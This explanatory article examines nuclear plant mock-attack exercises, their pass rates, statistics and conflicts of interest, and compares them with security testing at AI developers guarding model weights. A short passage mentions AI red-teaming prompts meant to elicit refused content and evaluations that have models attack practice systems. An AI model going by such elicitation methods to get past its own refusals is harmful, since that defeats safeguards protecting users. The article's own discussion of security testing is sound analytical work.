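# Mock attacks on nuclear sites and penetration tests of AI developers: what security tests can prove

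## What is a force-on-force exercise, and what is its equivalent at an AI developer?

A force-on-force exercise is a live mock attack on a nuclear site that tests whether the guards can protect a chosen target. One team plays the attackers and tries to reach the target, while the site's armed guards, called its protective force, try to stop them. Both sides carry simulated weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses commercial reactors, has run such exercises at power plants since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, runs its own.

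Inspectors also read security plans and check guards' training, alarms and barriers, but they can't learn from these checks whether the guards will reach their posts before the attackers reach the pumps. In February 2026, two decades into the modern programme, NRC staff wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses that plans and other documents do not readily show. In one of their examples, inspectors watched guards move and pick targets, then advised plants on how to keep guards from shooting one another.

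Developers of advanced AI systems have a similar worry. A thief needs only a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to run it, so developers have people try to break in to test their defences. Nuclear exercises have a much longer record, including tests that went wrong, and that record helps in judging what a security test can prove.

### The opponent and the target

No guard force can prepare for every conceivable attack, so the authorities decide in advance which attackers a site must be able to defeat. The official description of these attackers, called the design basis threat, covers their characteristics, equipment, means of attack and tactics, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. The exercises do not test a site against a stronger force. The NRC toughened the description after the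 attacks of September 11, 2001, and reassesses it periodically. It understandably keeps the details of its exercises from the public, so an outsider who hears that a plant won cannot tell how strong its opponent was.

Attackers at a power plant succeed if they wreck enough safety equipment to damage the fuel, and the NRC defines "enough" using target sets. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose joint loss would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core, or drain the spent fuel pool until the fuel is exposed, unless the operators did something extraordinary. If either of two pumps can cool the core by itself, destroying one achieves nothing, and the two together form a target set. The guards therefore succeed if they save any one item in the set.

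The list of target sets has to be right for any of this to work. The NRC's *Basis Document for Security Cornerstone of the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) warns that a site with an incomplete list might have a protective strategy that fails against the design basis threat. An exercise is a poor way to find such a gap, because the attackers go after a target set already on the list.

### Two regimes

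The NRC regulates private companies. A company that holds an NRC licence to run a plant (a licensee) pays for the guards and must show that they can prevent radiological sabotage, meaning damage to the core or the spent fuel that could release radiation. The NRC also oversees two fuel facilities that handle highly enriched uranium or similar material: BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee. These two must prevent theft as well as sabotage. Theft changes the guards' problem somewhat because a thief, unlike a saboteur, has to get out with the material.

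DOE's position is different because the government owns the weapons sites, while contractors run and guard them. The most important example here is the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which makes and dismantles weapon components and stores enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) records that in 2003 one contractor, BWXT Y-12, operated the site and another, Wackenhut Services, supplied the guards. DOE is therefore both the guards' customer and their overseer. It usually uses the term "performance test", of which a force-on-force exercise is strictly one type.

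Only the NRC's exercises rest on Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005 and which applies to licensed facilities. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2014), the NRC has these duties:

- It must conduct a security evaluation at least once every three years at each facility in the classes it considers appropriate, and the evaluation must include force-on-force exercises.
- The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable".
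- It must mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the result, as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate".
- It must ensure that the licensee corrects material defects in the guards' performance.
- It must report the results to two congressional committees every year, in a classified and an unclassified version.

The statute allows the NRC to suspend an evaluation that would compromise security during a heightened threat. It does not set a pass mark or the number of exercises per visit, or specify who plays the attackers or who writes the scenario. The NRC reduced the number of exercises in each inspection from three to two in 2014, and to one in January 2026.

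### An NRC-led exercise, from planning week to critique

The NRC tells the plant about the exercise in advance, both for safety and logistics and because the plant needs two sets of guards, one to keep protecting the site and one to fight the mock attackers. Advance notice is hard to avoid, but it means the exercise cannot measure how guards would react on an ordinary night when they aren't expecting an attack.

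Until July 2026, when the NRC brought in a new procedure, its inspectors prepared in the office and then spent two separate weeks on site. During the first, called planning week, they toured the plant, studied its protective strategy and played through attacks on a mock-up of the facility. These tabletop drills cover how many defenders there are, where they stand and what part the police and emergency officials would play, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. The inspectors then used what they had learned, along with earlier inspection reports, to write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command.

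At the end of the week the scenarios went to the mock adversary force, the team that plays the attackers. In early 2026 the industry managed both teams that the NRC used at power plants. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, administers one of them, the Composite Adversary Force. The mock adversary force turned each scenario into a detailed mission narrative. The inspectors approved the narrative and gave it to the licensee, which needed it to draw up the schedule of events and the umpires' assignments.

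For about two weeks after that handover, some people at the plant know the attack plan, and the guards who will fight the attack must not learn it. These people are called trusted agents. They belong to the organisation under test and have agreed to keep the plan from the defenders. If they reveal it, the exercise is worth very little, even if everyone fights well.

Between the two visits, the attackers also rehearsed and the plant prepared any simulations the exercise needed. After outside feedback, NRC staff planned to lengthen this interval to three weeks, starting in 2027. The licensee could also use the time to challenge parts of the scenario that it considered unrealistic, beyond the design basis threat or short on detail. Some right of objection is reasonable, because nobody learns anything from a mock attack that includes impossible feats. But it also gives the plant a say in how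 hard its own test will be, and NRC staff acknowledged in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that plants and inspectors had argued over scenarios.

The mock attack then took place during exercise week. The weapons fire blanks, and the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES) registers the hits. Each weapon carries a laser transmitter, and each participant wears sensors that react when a beam strikes them. The NRC supplied this equipment for its own exercises through an agreement with DOE, which also wrote the standard for testing and calibrating it. The laser simulates a bullet imperfectly, because a bush or a thin panel can block the beam but would not stop a round.

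Controllers, the umpires of the exercise, deal with cases like that. They pass information to the players and decide whether someone is out or may fight on. The NRC's *Performance Evaluation Program* (2025) is a procedure for checking the exercises that licensees run themselves at new and restarting plants. Inspectors who follow it look for problems such as controllers who are slow to rule on a player behind "false cover", excessive time-outs, faulty radios or MILES gear, and badly trained attackers who never challenged the guards. The NRC calls departures from a real fight "artificialities", and some of them are necessary to keep people from getting hurt.

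After the mock attack, the plant critiqued its own performance. Inspectors judged the critique as well as the exercise, and they checked that the plant entered every deficiency in its system for correcting problems. A plant that performed badly but understood why was in a better position than one that missed its own mistakes.

### Effective, ineffective, indeterminate

The inspectors then gave the exercise one of three main ratings. It was effective if the guards' strategy protected the selected target set from simulated destruction, and ineffective if the attackers destroyed or compromised every component of that set in the simulation. It was indeterminate if an anomaly skewed the result so badly that nobody could reliably tell the outcome.

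Failures by the controllers can make an exercise indeterminate, and so can a victory the guards win with methods that neither the site's strategy nor their training had foreseen. The NRC wants to know whether the strategy works, and a lucky improvised win does not show that it does. The NRC also lists a fourth result, "marginal", for an exercise in which the guards saved the target set as a whole but the attackers destroyed part of it before the guards neutralised them.

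The NRC counted an ineffective exercise as a failure of the protective strategy but recorded it as a "Green" finding, the lowest of its four grades of significance. The plant had to correct the problem. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of April 2, the NRC's commissioners approved a new way of describing outcomes that emphasizes learning. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle, licensees would conduct the exercises and the NRC would only observe. The old labels still matter because they appear in the historical record.

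An effective result also applies only to one target set, one plan of attack and the guards who took part that day. When NRC staff argued for keeping two exercises per inspection, they said a single exercise may end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack.

### How DOE combines simulation with live tests

Live tests are expensive. Y-12 officials told the inspector general's staff in 2003 that each one cost between $50,000 and $85,000. At that price a site cannot test every combination of target, route and number of attackers live, so DOE sites run most of them on a computer. Y-12 used a program called the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS) to simulate how the guards would respond to a given threat. It then staged some of the simulated attacks live to check the model and gather realistic data for its security plan.

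Simulations are easy to repeat, but their results depend on analysts' assumptions about how fast guards move, how accurately they shoot and how long barriers hold. Live tests can check these assumptions, but only for the few scenarios that a site can stage. Much of DOE's confidence in a site's defences must therefore rest on simulations, with live tests as spot checks.

Disagreement between a simulation and a test is useful because it suggests that one of them is flawed. In June 2003, simulations predicted that Y-12's guards would decisively lose two of four scenarios, but the guards won all four. The site manager rightly suspected the test. Two of the guards had seen the simulations the day before.

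DOE also chooses its scenarios differently from the NRC. Its assessors pick one from a catalogue for the site they are testing, NRC staff found when they compared the two agencies' methods. A vulnerability assessment team at the site writes the entries, and a federal security official there approves them. The NRC's inspectors developed their scenarios during each inspection. A catalogue saves work and makes results easier to compare, but people at the site know what is in it.

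### The equivalent at an AI developer

An AI developer mainly needs to protect its model weights. It also needs to protect its training code, unreleased research, customers' data and the accounts staff use to control its systems. The danger to the weights is theft, so a developer resembles the fuel facilities in Virginia and Tennessee more than it resembles a power plant. Unlike uranium, however, weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never notice.

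A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems or premises, under an agreement that sets out what the attackers may touch and when they must stop. The attackers may be specialists from an outside security firm or the organisation's own staff. They might send deceptive emails, exploit a software fault, use a stolen password or talk their way into an office. An ordinary penetration test produces a list of weaknesses, and the defenders may well know that it is happening.

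A red-team exercise is closer to a force-on-force exercise than a penetration test is. It lasts longer than a penetration test, imitates a particular kind of attacker and also tests whether the defenders notice and respond, so only a few trusted people at the developer should know about it. A threat-led penetration test is a red-team exercise on live systems, which the testers plan using intelligence about real attackers and carry out under rules set by an authority.

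Both sides need to agree beforehand on what counts as success. The attackers might succeed by gaining control of an account that can copy the weights, or by taking a harmless marker file from where the weights are stored. Taking the real weights would create the risk that the test is about. The defenders succeed if they block the attackers, or detect them and shut them out, before the attackers reach their goal.

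"Red-teaming" is a confusing word because people who work on AI also use it for two activities that have little to do with guarding a company. In the first, testers write prompts to get a model to produce something it should refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In the second, evaluators measure a model's hacking skill by having it attack practice systems and recording how far it gets. The model is the attacker in this second activity, whereas people testing a developer's security try to steal the model.

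Results from one kind of test do not carry over to another. A model can refuse every harmful request and still be stored on a server that an intruder can reach, and a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. A model's high score for hacking skill gives its developer more reason to guard the weights, but it doesn't measure how well they are guarded.

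## How often have the mock attackers won, and what does a pass rate prove?

By 1998, the mock attackers had won at nearly half of the US power plants the NRC had tested. In recent years they have won about one exercise in 28. Plant security has very probably improved, but the tests changed too. No single plant goes through enough exercises to show that its guards would usually win.

### The programme of the 1990s

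The NRC's Inspector General traces the agency's mock attacks back to 1982, but the early results still debated come from the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE), which ran from 1991 to 2001. No law or regulation required OSRE, but every licensee agreed to take part. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of the 57 (47 percent) the guards could not stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. These counts come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) by Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has long pressed the NRC for stricter security.

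The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the reports on all 80 evaluations, 12 of which were second visits. *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) counted a plant as failing if the guards lost at least one exercise in an evaluation. The share of plants that failed by this definition is higher than the attackers' chance of winning any one exercise. If each evaluation had three exercises and the attackers had a 19 percent chance of winning each, they would win at least once at 47 percent of plants.

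GAO's figures add up to 29 failures in the 80 evaluations, or 36 percent. Combined with Lyman's count, they imply only two failures in the last 23 evaluations. Security may have improved that quickly, but it is at least as likely that the two counts are based on different definitions of failure.

Lyman and GAO also disagree about who played the attackers. Lyman writes that the NRC provided them, and press reports in 1998 also described NRC teams attacking the plants. According to GAO, the licensees used managers, off-duty guards and guards from other licensees. GAO's account is more convincing because its staff had read all 80 reports and interviewed NRC officials. Lyman adds that the NRC chose the scenarios and had help from Special Forces contractors, so most likely the NRC planned the attacks and the industry's own people carried them out.

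### Cancelled and reinstated in 1998

According to Lyman, the NRC cancelled OSRE in the summer of 1998 after the industry, embarrassed by the results, lobbied against it. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, dated the cancellation to September and reported that NRC spokesmen had cited the budget. The decision must have come earlier, because David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the OSRE team, filed a formal dissent against it in August.

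Orrik dissented through an internal procedure called Differing Professional View. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* lists three colleagues from one regional office alongside him. Senior managers refused to change their minds, and the dissenters went to the press. On November 3, 1998, the Los Angeles Times quoted Orrik in *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* as saying that a mock attack team at one reactor had reached and "sabotaged" enough equipment to melt the core.

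The next day the NRC (1998) called such reports misleading. It pointed out that its other inspections continued, as did licensees' own checks. But none of those inspections had guards fight off a mock attack. Edward Markey, a member of Congress from Massachusetts, sent the agency questions that same day. On November 10 the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, ordered the staff to restart the programme immediately, beginning with the 11 plants that had never had an evaluation (NRC, 1998). The NRC (1999) sent Markey detailed answers the following May.

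Jackson also agreed to re-examine the programme to address some of the industry's concerns. The industry wanted plants to run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik filed a second dissent against this plan. Lyman writes that the NRC was on course to adopt it anyway when the attacks of September 11, 2001, made any weakening of security politically unpopular.

### What GAO found in 2003

The official in charge of OSRE told GAO that the NRC had left several capabilities in the design basis threat out of the exercises because the attackers would otherwise have won too often and the programme might not have survived. After 1998, that fear was plausible. The NRC planned to include every capability in a second round of evaluations that began in 2000, but none of them did so before the programme stopped in September 2001. DOE, by contrast, tested its own sites against the full threat and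 often went beyond it.

This admission affects how to interpret every pass rate in the record, because the people who set a test's difficulty can largely determine how many plants pass. In the 1990s, those people had a reason to keep failures down.

Plants also received up to 12 months' notice. NRC officials told GAO that many plants used the time to add guards, fences or defensive positions. In at least 45 of the 80 evaluations, the plant had either strengthened its defences in this way or given its guards extra training. Plants failed 10 of those 45 evaluations (22 percent). They failed 19 of the other 35 (54 percent), in which, according to the reports, they relied on the defences in their security plans. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. However, plants chose whether to prepare, and those that did may have been better run to begin with.

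Even 54 percent may be too low. The reports mention extra guards in only 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that plants had used more guards than their plans required in 52 of the first 55, by an average of 80 percent. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations used only the planned number of guards, so at least seven of the 35 evaluations counted as having no extra guards did have them. Plants with their everyday guard force may therefore have lost more often than GAO's comparison suggests.

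After the evaluation, a plant could go back to its old level of security. The NRC could not object, because it could only hold a plant to its security plan, which didn't include the extra measures. DOE allowed its sites to prepare too, but required them to write any improvements into their plans and sent inspectors back to check. In November 2000 the NRC banned extra guards, positions and barriers for the exercises, but it carried out only eight more evaluations before the programme ended.

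GAO found several other weaknesses:

- The guards who played the attackers had trained only to defend a plant, and the managers who joined them had little training of any kind. Some of these attackers had an interest in losing.
- Most participants carried rubber guns, and licensee employees had to judge who had been hit. In one exercise they could not tell when anyone had "fired".
- The NRC visited each plant about once every eight years, while DOE's rules called for an exercise at every site each year.
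- The NRC aimed to send its report within 45 days but took 98 on average. It then gave plants an average of 51 more days to make permanent repairs, so a known weakness could last nearly five months with only a temporary fix.

The NRC replied that GAO was describing the past and had ignored the changes since September 11. GAO answered that it could assess only the old programme, because the NRC had suspended it and not yet settled on a new one. GAO had also set out to judge the NRC's oversight, not the security of individual plants.

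Most of these weaknesses (extra guards, amateur attackers and a reduced threat) made the exercises easier for the guards to win, though rubber guns could have favoured either side. The guards still lost at 27 of 57 plants. An attack on an ordinary day, by people with all the capabilities in the design basis threat, would probably have succeeded at more plants.

### Recent results

When the NRC rebuilt the programme, it moved to a three-year cycle and replaced the rubber guns with MILES. The industry has supplied a standing attack team since 2004. The table below shows the results, excluding cancelled exercises, from the agency's annual *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Power Reactors* for 2021 to 2024 and from its 2025 report.

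| Year | Effective | Indeterminate | Marginal | Ineffective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| 2022 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 34 |
| 2023 | 33 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| 2024 | 34 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 2025 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 33 |

The 2021 row is unreliable because the NRC's results add up to 19, which is also the number of inspections, but it graded only 14 exercises, one at each of 12 plants and two at a fuel facility. Because of the pandemic, it ran one exercise instead of the usual two at those plants and only limited, ungraded drills at six others.

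From 2022 to 2025 the attackers won 5 of 140 exercises, or 3.6 percent. Each year since 2018 has had between zero and two ineffective exercises. For 2014, Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* reported one failure in 23 exercises. Later results will be harder to compare with these because the NRC is dropping the formal outcome labels.

Lyman writes that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year. This is compatible with a loss rate of 3.6 percent per exercise, because a plant normally went through two exercises per inspection. There were 73 inspections with graded exercises from 2022 to 2025, so five losses come to about 7 percent of inspections if each happened in a different inspection. The 7 percent figure, not the 3.6 percent, is the one to compare with the 47 percent of the 1990s.

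The number of losses also leaves out indeterminate exercises and inspectors' findings. In 2024 the attackers won none of the 38 exercises, but four were indeterminate, so nobody knows who would have won them. If the attackers had won all seven indeterminate exercises from 2022 to 2025, their share of wins would rise from 3.6 to 8.6 percent. Inspectors also recorded ten findings from force-on-force inspections at power plants in 2024, compared with four in 2023 and five in 2025, even though 2024 was the only one of those three years without a loss.

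### Why the attackers win less often

Plants are better defended than they were in the 1990s. After September 11, the NRC ordered licensees to strengthen barriers, improve guards' training and limit their working hours, and it issued a tougher design basis threat in 2003. Lyman, a harsh critic of the agency, agrees that plants' performance has improved significantly since the OSRE years. On paper at least, the guards now win more often against a stronger opponent.

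The words "on paper" are needed because of the secrecy around the exercises. The public learned that OSRE had left out part of the threat only because an official told GAO. The published results do not show how much of today's threat the mock attackers simulate.

Some of the fall comes from running fewer exercises per inspection. If the attackers have a 19 percent chance of winning each exercise, they will win at least once at 47 percent of plants in three exercises, 34 percent in two and 19 percent in one. The NRC cut the number of exercises per inspection in 2014 and again in 2026, which reduced the share of plants that could be expected to fail even if the guards had not improved. This effect is too small to explain a drop to 7 percent by itself, but it will make the results of future inspections look better than older ones.

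In its reports for 2021 and 2022, the NRC attributed a decline in force-on-force findings to more mature security programmes at the plants and to inspectors increasingly taking a "risk-informed" approach, focusing on the problems they consider most important. For 2021 it also cited pandemic measures, which had shortened visits and removed alarm stations, cameras and intrusion sensors from the limited drills. So findings fell partly because inspectors searched less. But these explanations don't apply to losses, which held steady at about one or two per 20 inspections while findings fell. The large drop in losses came earlier, sometime between the end of OSRE and 2014.

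Preparation is the hardest factor to weigh. Plants still know when the exercise will take place, and the 2000 ban covered extra guards, positions and barriers but not extra training. GAO's comparison from the 1990s, with failure rates of 22 and 54 percent, suggests that preparation can make a large difference, although it did not separate training from reinforcements. Training hard for the exercise makes a plant safer if the guards keep their skills afterwards, but if those skills fade within months, the result overstates the plant's security for most of the three years between exercises. The published results cannot show which happens, because they all come from announced exercises.

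Better defences probably explain much of the fall, since neither arithmetic nor pandemic rules come close to accounting for it. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to preparation and to scenarios that are easier than they look.

### What a few exercises can prove

Even a perfectly realistic test is weak evidence if it is repeated only a few times. Suppose each exercise in 2025 was an independent trial and the attackers had the same chance of winning every time. They won 2 of 33, or 6 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with that result, is about 1 to 20 percent. If the marginal exercise also counts as a loss for the guards, the interval is about 2 to 24 percent. Pooling the 140 exercises from 2022 to 2025 narrows it to between 1 and 8 percent.

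These intervals describe the average across all plants. A neighbour or an insurer wants to know about one plant, for which there is far less evidence. If the attackers win an exercise at that plant with probability *p*, the guards win *n* exercises in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest value that a clean record does not rule out at 95 percent confidence. Any higher value would produce such a record less than one time in 20.

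If the attackers succeed with probability *p*, the defenders win twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)². Setting this to 0.05 gives *p* = 0.78, so two straight wins cannot rule out that the attackers would succeed in 78 percent of attempts. An inspection can now provide only one win, and after one win the limit is 95 percent.

| Consecutive wins by the guards | Highest loss probability not ruled out | Years needed at two exercises every three years | Years needed at one every three years |
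|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 39% | 9 | 18 |
| 29 | 10% | 43.5 | 87 |
| 59 | 5% | 88.5 | 177 |

To show that its guards would lose less than 10 percent of the time, a plant needs them to win 29 exercises in a row, which would take about 43 years on the old schedule. If they lose once, the plant needs 46 exercises, which would take 69 years. By then it would have replaced its guards, weapons and protective strategy several times, and the early wins would be evidence about a defence that no longer existed.

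Results from other plants, along with inspections of training and equipment, make it very unlikely that a typical plant would lose 78 percent of its fights. A more realistic worry is a plant that would lose 30 percent of the time. Its guards would still win both exercises in 49 percent of inspections, leaving the inspectors with no loss to investigate.

A loss is much more informative than a pass. Unless the exercise itself was faulty, a single loss shows that the defence has a weakness, and inspectors can trace how the attackers got through. Exercises are therefore useful for finding faults but provide poor evidence that none exist.

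All of these calculations treat exercises as independent random trials with a fixed probability, which they are not. The two exercises in an inspection involved the same plant, the same protective strategy and many of the same people, so a second win added less information than a win at another plant would have. Counting inspections instead of exercises is one way to allow for this. If the two losses in 2025 happened at different sites, 2 of 18 inspections included a loss, and the interval for that rate runs from about 1 to 35 percent.

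Plants also differ from one another, and an average doesn't show by how much. An average loss rate of 6 percent could mean that every plant loses 6 percent of its exercises, or that one plant in 17 always loses and the others never do. The first would call for modest improvements everywhere, and the second for urgent work at a few sites. A plant's probability of losing also changes over time, since a plant that loses has to correct the problem. The NRC included the results of a re-inspection among its effective exercises for 2023.

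Inspectors also aim their scenarios at weak points rather than drawing them at random, so guards may lose more often in exercises than they would against a clumsy attacker. Advance notice biases the results the other way, because it helps the guards. Confidence intervals don't account for either bias. Real attackers, unlike mock ones, could choose their plant. If they could tell which one was weakest, the loss rate there would matter far more than the industry average.

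## Can the company that guards the plants also supply the attackers?

From 2004, one company, Wackenhut, guarded about half of the US nuclear power sites and also ran the team that attacked them in the NRC's exercises. None of the official reviews found that the team had gone easy on a plant. But a half-hearted attack is hard to tell from a real attempt that failed, and the main safeguards were promises that the NRC could not enforce.

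### How the industry came to supply the team

When the NRC rebuilt its exercises after September 11, 2001, it ran pilots at 14 plants. The mock attackers were still improvised teams of local police officers and guards, some of whom worked at the plant being tested. The NRC (2004) later wrote that the attackers seemed to be doing their best, but that some did not attack as a well-trained enemy would. The agency decided it needed a standing team trained in offence.

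In December 2003, NRC staff gave the five-member Commission that heads the agency a choice of five options. They appear in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), the report of a special inquiry into what followed:

1. Keep using whatever team each licensee assembled for its own exercise.
2. Set standards and have each licensee train its own team to meet them.
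3. Set standards and have the industry as a whole select and train a pool of attackers.
4. Use NRC employees or contractors.
5. Use people from elsewhere in the federal government.

The staff recommended option 3, mainly because the attackers would return to their plants after two or three years and teach their colleagues what they had learned. An in-house NRC team would have required hiring 40 people, which the staff could not do by the Commission's deadline of October 2004. The Commission approved the industry pool on December 23 but told the staff to be ready with option 4 if the industry's team performed poorly.

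Industry representatives had opposed a single team of attackers, arguing that a permanent team would keep improving until it was stronger than the design basis threat. They preferred to let each licensee train its own team. The objection was reasonable, but it also shows that the industry expected a professional team to be harder to beat.

The list of options left out DOE's written offer, made in June 2003, to supply the NRC with permanent teams of attackers and controllers. DOE would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, the Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded Y-12. Wackenhut would then still have taken part in the exercises, but through a subsidiary that guarded no power plants.

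The omission may have affected the decision. The NRC manager who developed the options said he had told the Commission in a briefing that DOE could supply the attackers under option 4 and meet the deadline. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing about a DOE proposal, and one of them had rejected option 4 because he thought it would take too long. Another official remembered that the staff doubted that DOE had enough people. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that the offer was viable and belonged on the list. The chairman might have voted the same way anyway, because he believed the industry should be responsible for the team.

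### The contract and the objection

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked for bids in April 2004, received two and gave Wackenhut a three-year contract in June to create the Composite Adversary Force. It chose Wackenhut because the company already had the staff, the administrative systems and experience with nuclear exercises. NRC officials stayed out of the selection, some of them deliberately, to avoid influencing it. The manager who developed the options had imagined NEI running the team itself with guards on loan from across the industry, and had never considered that it might hire a security company.

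The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this "a blatant conflict of interest" in a July letter to the NRC's chairman. It said that Wackenhut guarded 30 of the 64 nuclear sites, and it cited the company's record, including cheating at Y-12. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, put the number at 31 and argued that a company could easily have its attackers hold back at a plant whose guard contract it wanted to keep.

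Wackenhut could also have gained by attacking its competitors' sites harder, a possibility an NRC division director raised when he heard about the contract. No plant owner could complain about a hard attack alone, because exercises are meant to provide one. But if some plants faced harder attacks than others, their results would not be comparable, and an owner choosing between guard companies might misjudge which was better.

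Mock attackers could go easy on the guards in simple ways. One could hesitate at a fence or choose poor cover, and either would look like an ordinary mistake. Someone on the team could also tell the guards which target it planned to attack.

Wackenhut also had a reason to attack well, because NEI could end the contract on ten days' notice if the team fell below the required standard. But NEI represents the companies that own the plants, so the industry that paid for strong attackers also suffered when they won. That conflict of interest would have remained even if NEI had hired a company that guarded no plants.

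### The NRC's reply

In September 2004, the NRC told POGO that the NRC, not the attackers, "designs, runs, and evaluates the results of" the exercises. The attackers did not set the objectives, boundaries or timelines, and NRC staff and contractors watched them throughout. Replying to other letters that October, the NRC (2004) added that Wackenhut's familiarity with the plants should make its team a more knowledgeable opponent.

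The October response also said that the team "plans and conducts" the attacks in consultation with the NRC, which sounds like a different division of labour. The team did write the detailed plan of attack. Inspectors could reject a weak plan, but they had less control over how vigorously the attackers carried it out.

Wackenhut officials argued that any security company would have faced the same complaint, because one company or another guards every plant. This is true only if the attackers had to come from a company that guards power plants, and DOE's offer suggests they did not. One commissioner made a better point in Wackenhut's defence, that the earlier programme had been worse because guards had sometimes attacked their own plant and fought their own colleagues.

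### Three commitments

The NRC asked NEI to deal with the perceived conflict, and NEI made three commitments in a letter of September 10, 2004.

| Commitment | How others could check it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| The head of the attack team reports directly to Wackenhut's chief executive | An NRC official read the organisation chart and met the chief executive; NEI had to take the chief executive's word | The chief executive was still responsible for both the attackers and the guards |
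| Team members come from all nuclear sites, including those that competitors guard | Team roster | About two-thirds of the team still came from Wackenhut |
| Nobody attacks their home site | Team roster | A Wackenhut guard could attack another plant that Wackenhut guarded |

Before the letter, the head of the attack team reported to the president of the division that supplied the guards, so one executive was in charge of both attack and defence. Under the first commitment, the two sides still shared a boss, but one level higher. An organisation chart can confirm that change, but not who influenced the head of the attack team in practice.

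The second commitment was probably the most useful. If a Wackenhut manager had told the team to hold back, about a third of the people who heard the order would have worked for other companies and had little reason to keep quiet. The commitment would have done less to stop one attacker from secretly holding back or leaking the plan on their own.

### The 2006 inquiry

The NRC Office of the Inspector General judged that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to reduce the conflict, and that the NRC's inspection teams had adequate means of detecting irregularities or a leaked scenario. Its investigators observed exercises at three plants (San Onofre, Vermont Yankee and Oconee) and interviewed attackers and guards. They found no sign that anyone had compromised the scenarios or that the guards knew them in advance.

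It also found that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's guards and its attackers, or be certain that the two sides had not exchanged scenario details. NEI and Wackenhut had made their commitments voluntarily, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them. NEI's head of security said he would tell the NRC if Wackenhut broke a commitment, but nothing obliged him to.

These findings are compatible, and the favourable ones deserve as much weight as the critical ones. The investigators went to the plants, and their willingness to fault the NRC on other points makes it less likely that they were protecting the agency. But they saw only three exercises. By the formula used earlier for guards' winning streaks, as many as 63 percent of all exercises could have been compromised even though those three were clean. Even that figure assumes that the investigators would have recognised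 a compromised exercise and that nobody behaved better because they were there.

### Trusted agents and leaked schedules

Trusted agents in the NRC's programme, who included some NEI and Wackenhut staff, signed a Trusted Agent Agreement or a Special Trusted Agent Agreement. For each inspection, the NRC's team leader and a plant contact decided who at the plant needed to know the plan.

This system had gaps. NEI's project manager signed the special agreement and passed the exercise schedule to the head of Wackenhut's attack team, who had not signed one beforehand. The NRC did not require the attackers to sign, because they had already passed security checks, but the head of the team chose to have them sign before each inspection.

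The schedule also went out much earlier than necessary. The NRC told plants about their exercises ten weeks ahead, but in January 2005 it gave a six-month schedule to NEI, which only forwarded it to Wackenhut. From March, the NRC sent NEI three months at a time. Two NRC contractors received the schedule for the next three years, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General saw no operational need for that.

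At least one exercise date may have leaked. An official at one licensee had tried to learn a date as early as possible, and an employee of that licensee, on loan to NEI, may have supplied it. People with access to the schedule also changed jobs. NEI's project manager had left by December 2005, leaving the schedule in a filing cabinet and the keys with his supervisor. His successor soon went to work for a licensee.

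Leaking the date of a mock attack does less damage than leaking the scenario, since every plant eventually learns the date anyway. But a leaked date gives the plant more time to prepare, and in the 1990s the plants that prepared failed much less often than the others.

### What later reviewers saw

A plant can reveal an attack scenario to its guards even if the attackers' employer does not. GAO auditors watched three inspections at two sites, and *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports lapses at two of the inspections. During a safety check before one exercise, a plant employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers were after. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up positions inside the site before the exercise started. Many people also had access to the scenarios after signing a nondisclosure form. The attacks usually began soon after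 the agreed start time, so guards could guess when to expect them.

The same auditors saw evidence that the attackers did not generally go easy on the guards. At one site, some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three exercises. In two of them they reached their targets, though it was unclear whether the guards had already "killed" them. The licensee told the auditors that it spent $37 million on improvements over the following six months, and the site did well when the NRC tested it again. However, GAO did not say which company guarded the site, so the case doesn't show how Wackenhut's attackers treated Wackenhut's guards.

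Three years later, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009) reported that most of the NRC regional staff interviewed found the inspections excessively adversarial and blamed both headquarters staff and the attack team. Headquarters staff who gave an opinion considered the exercises a fair test. The auditors judged the programme's controls adequate.

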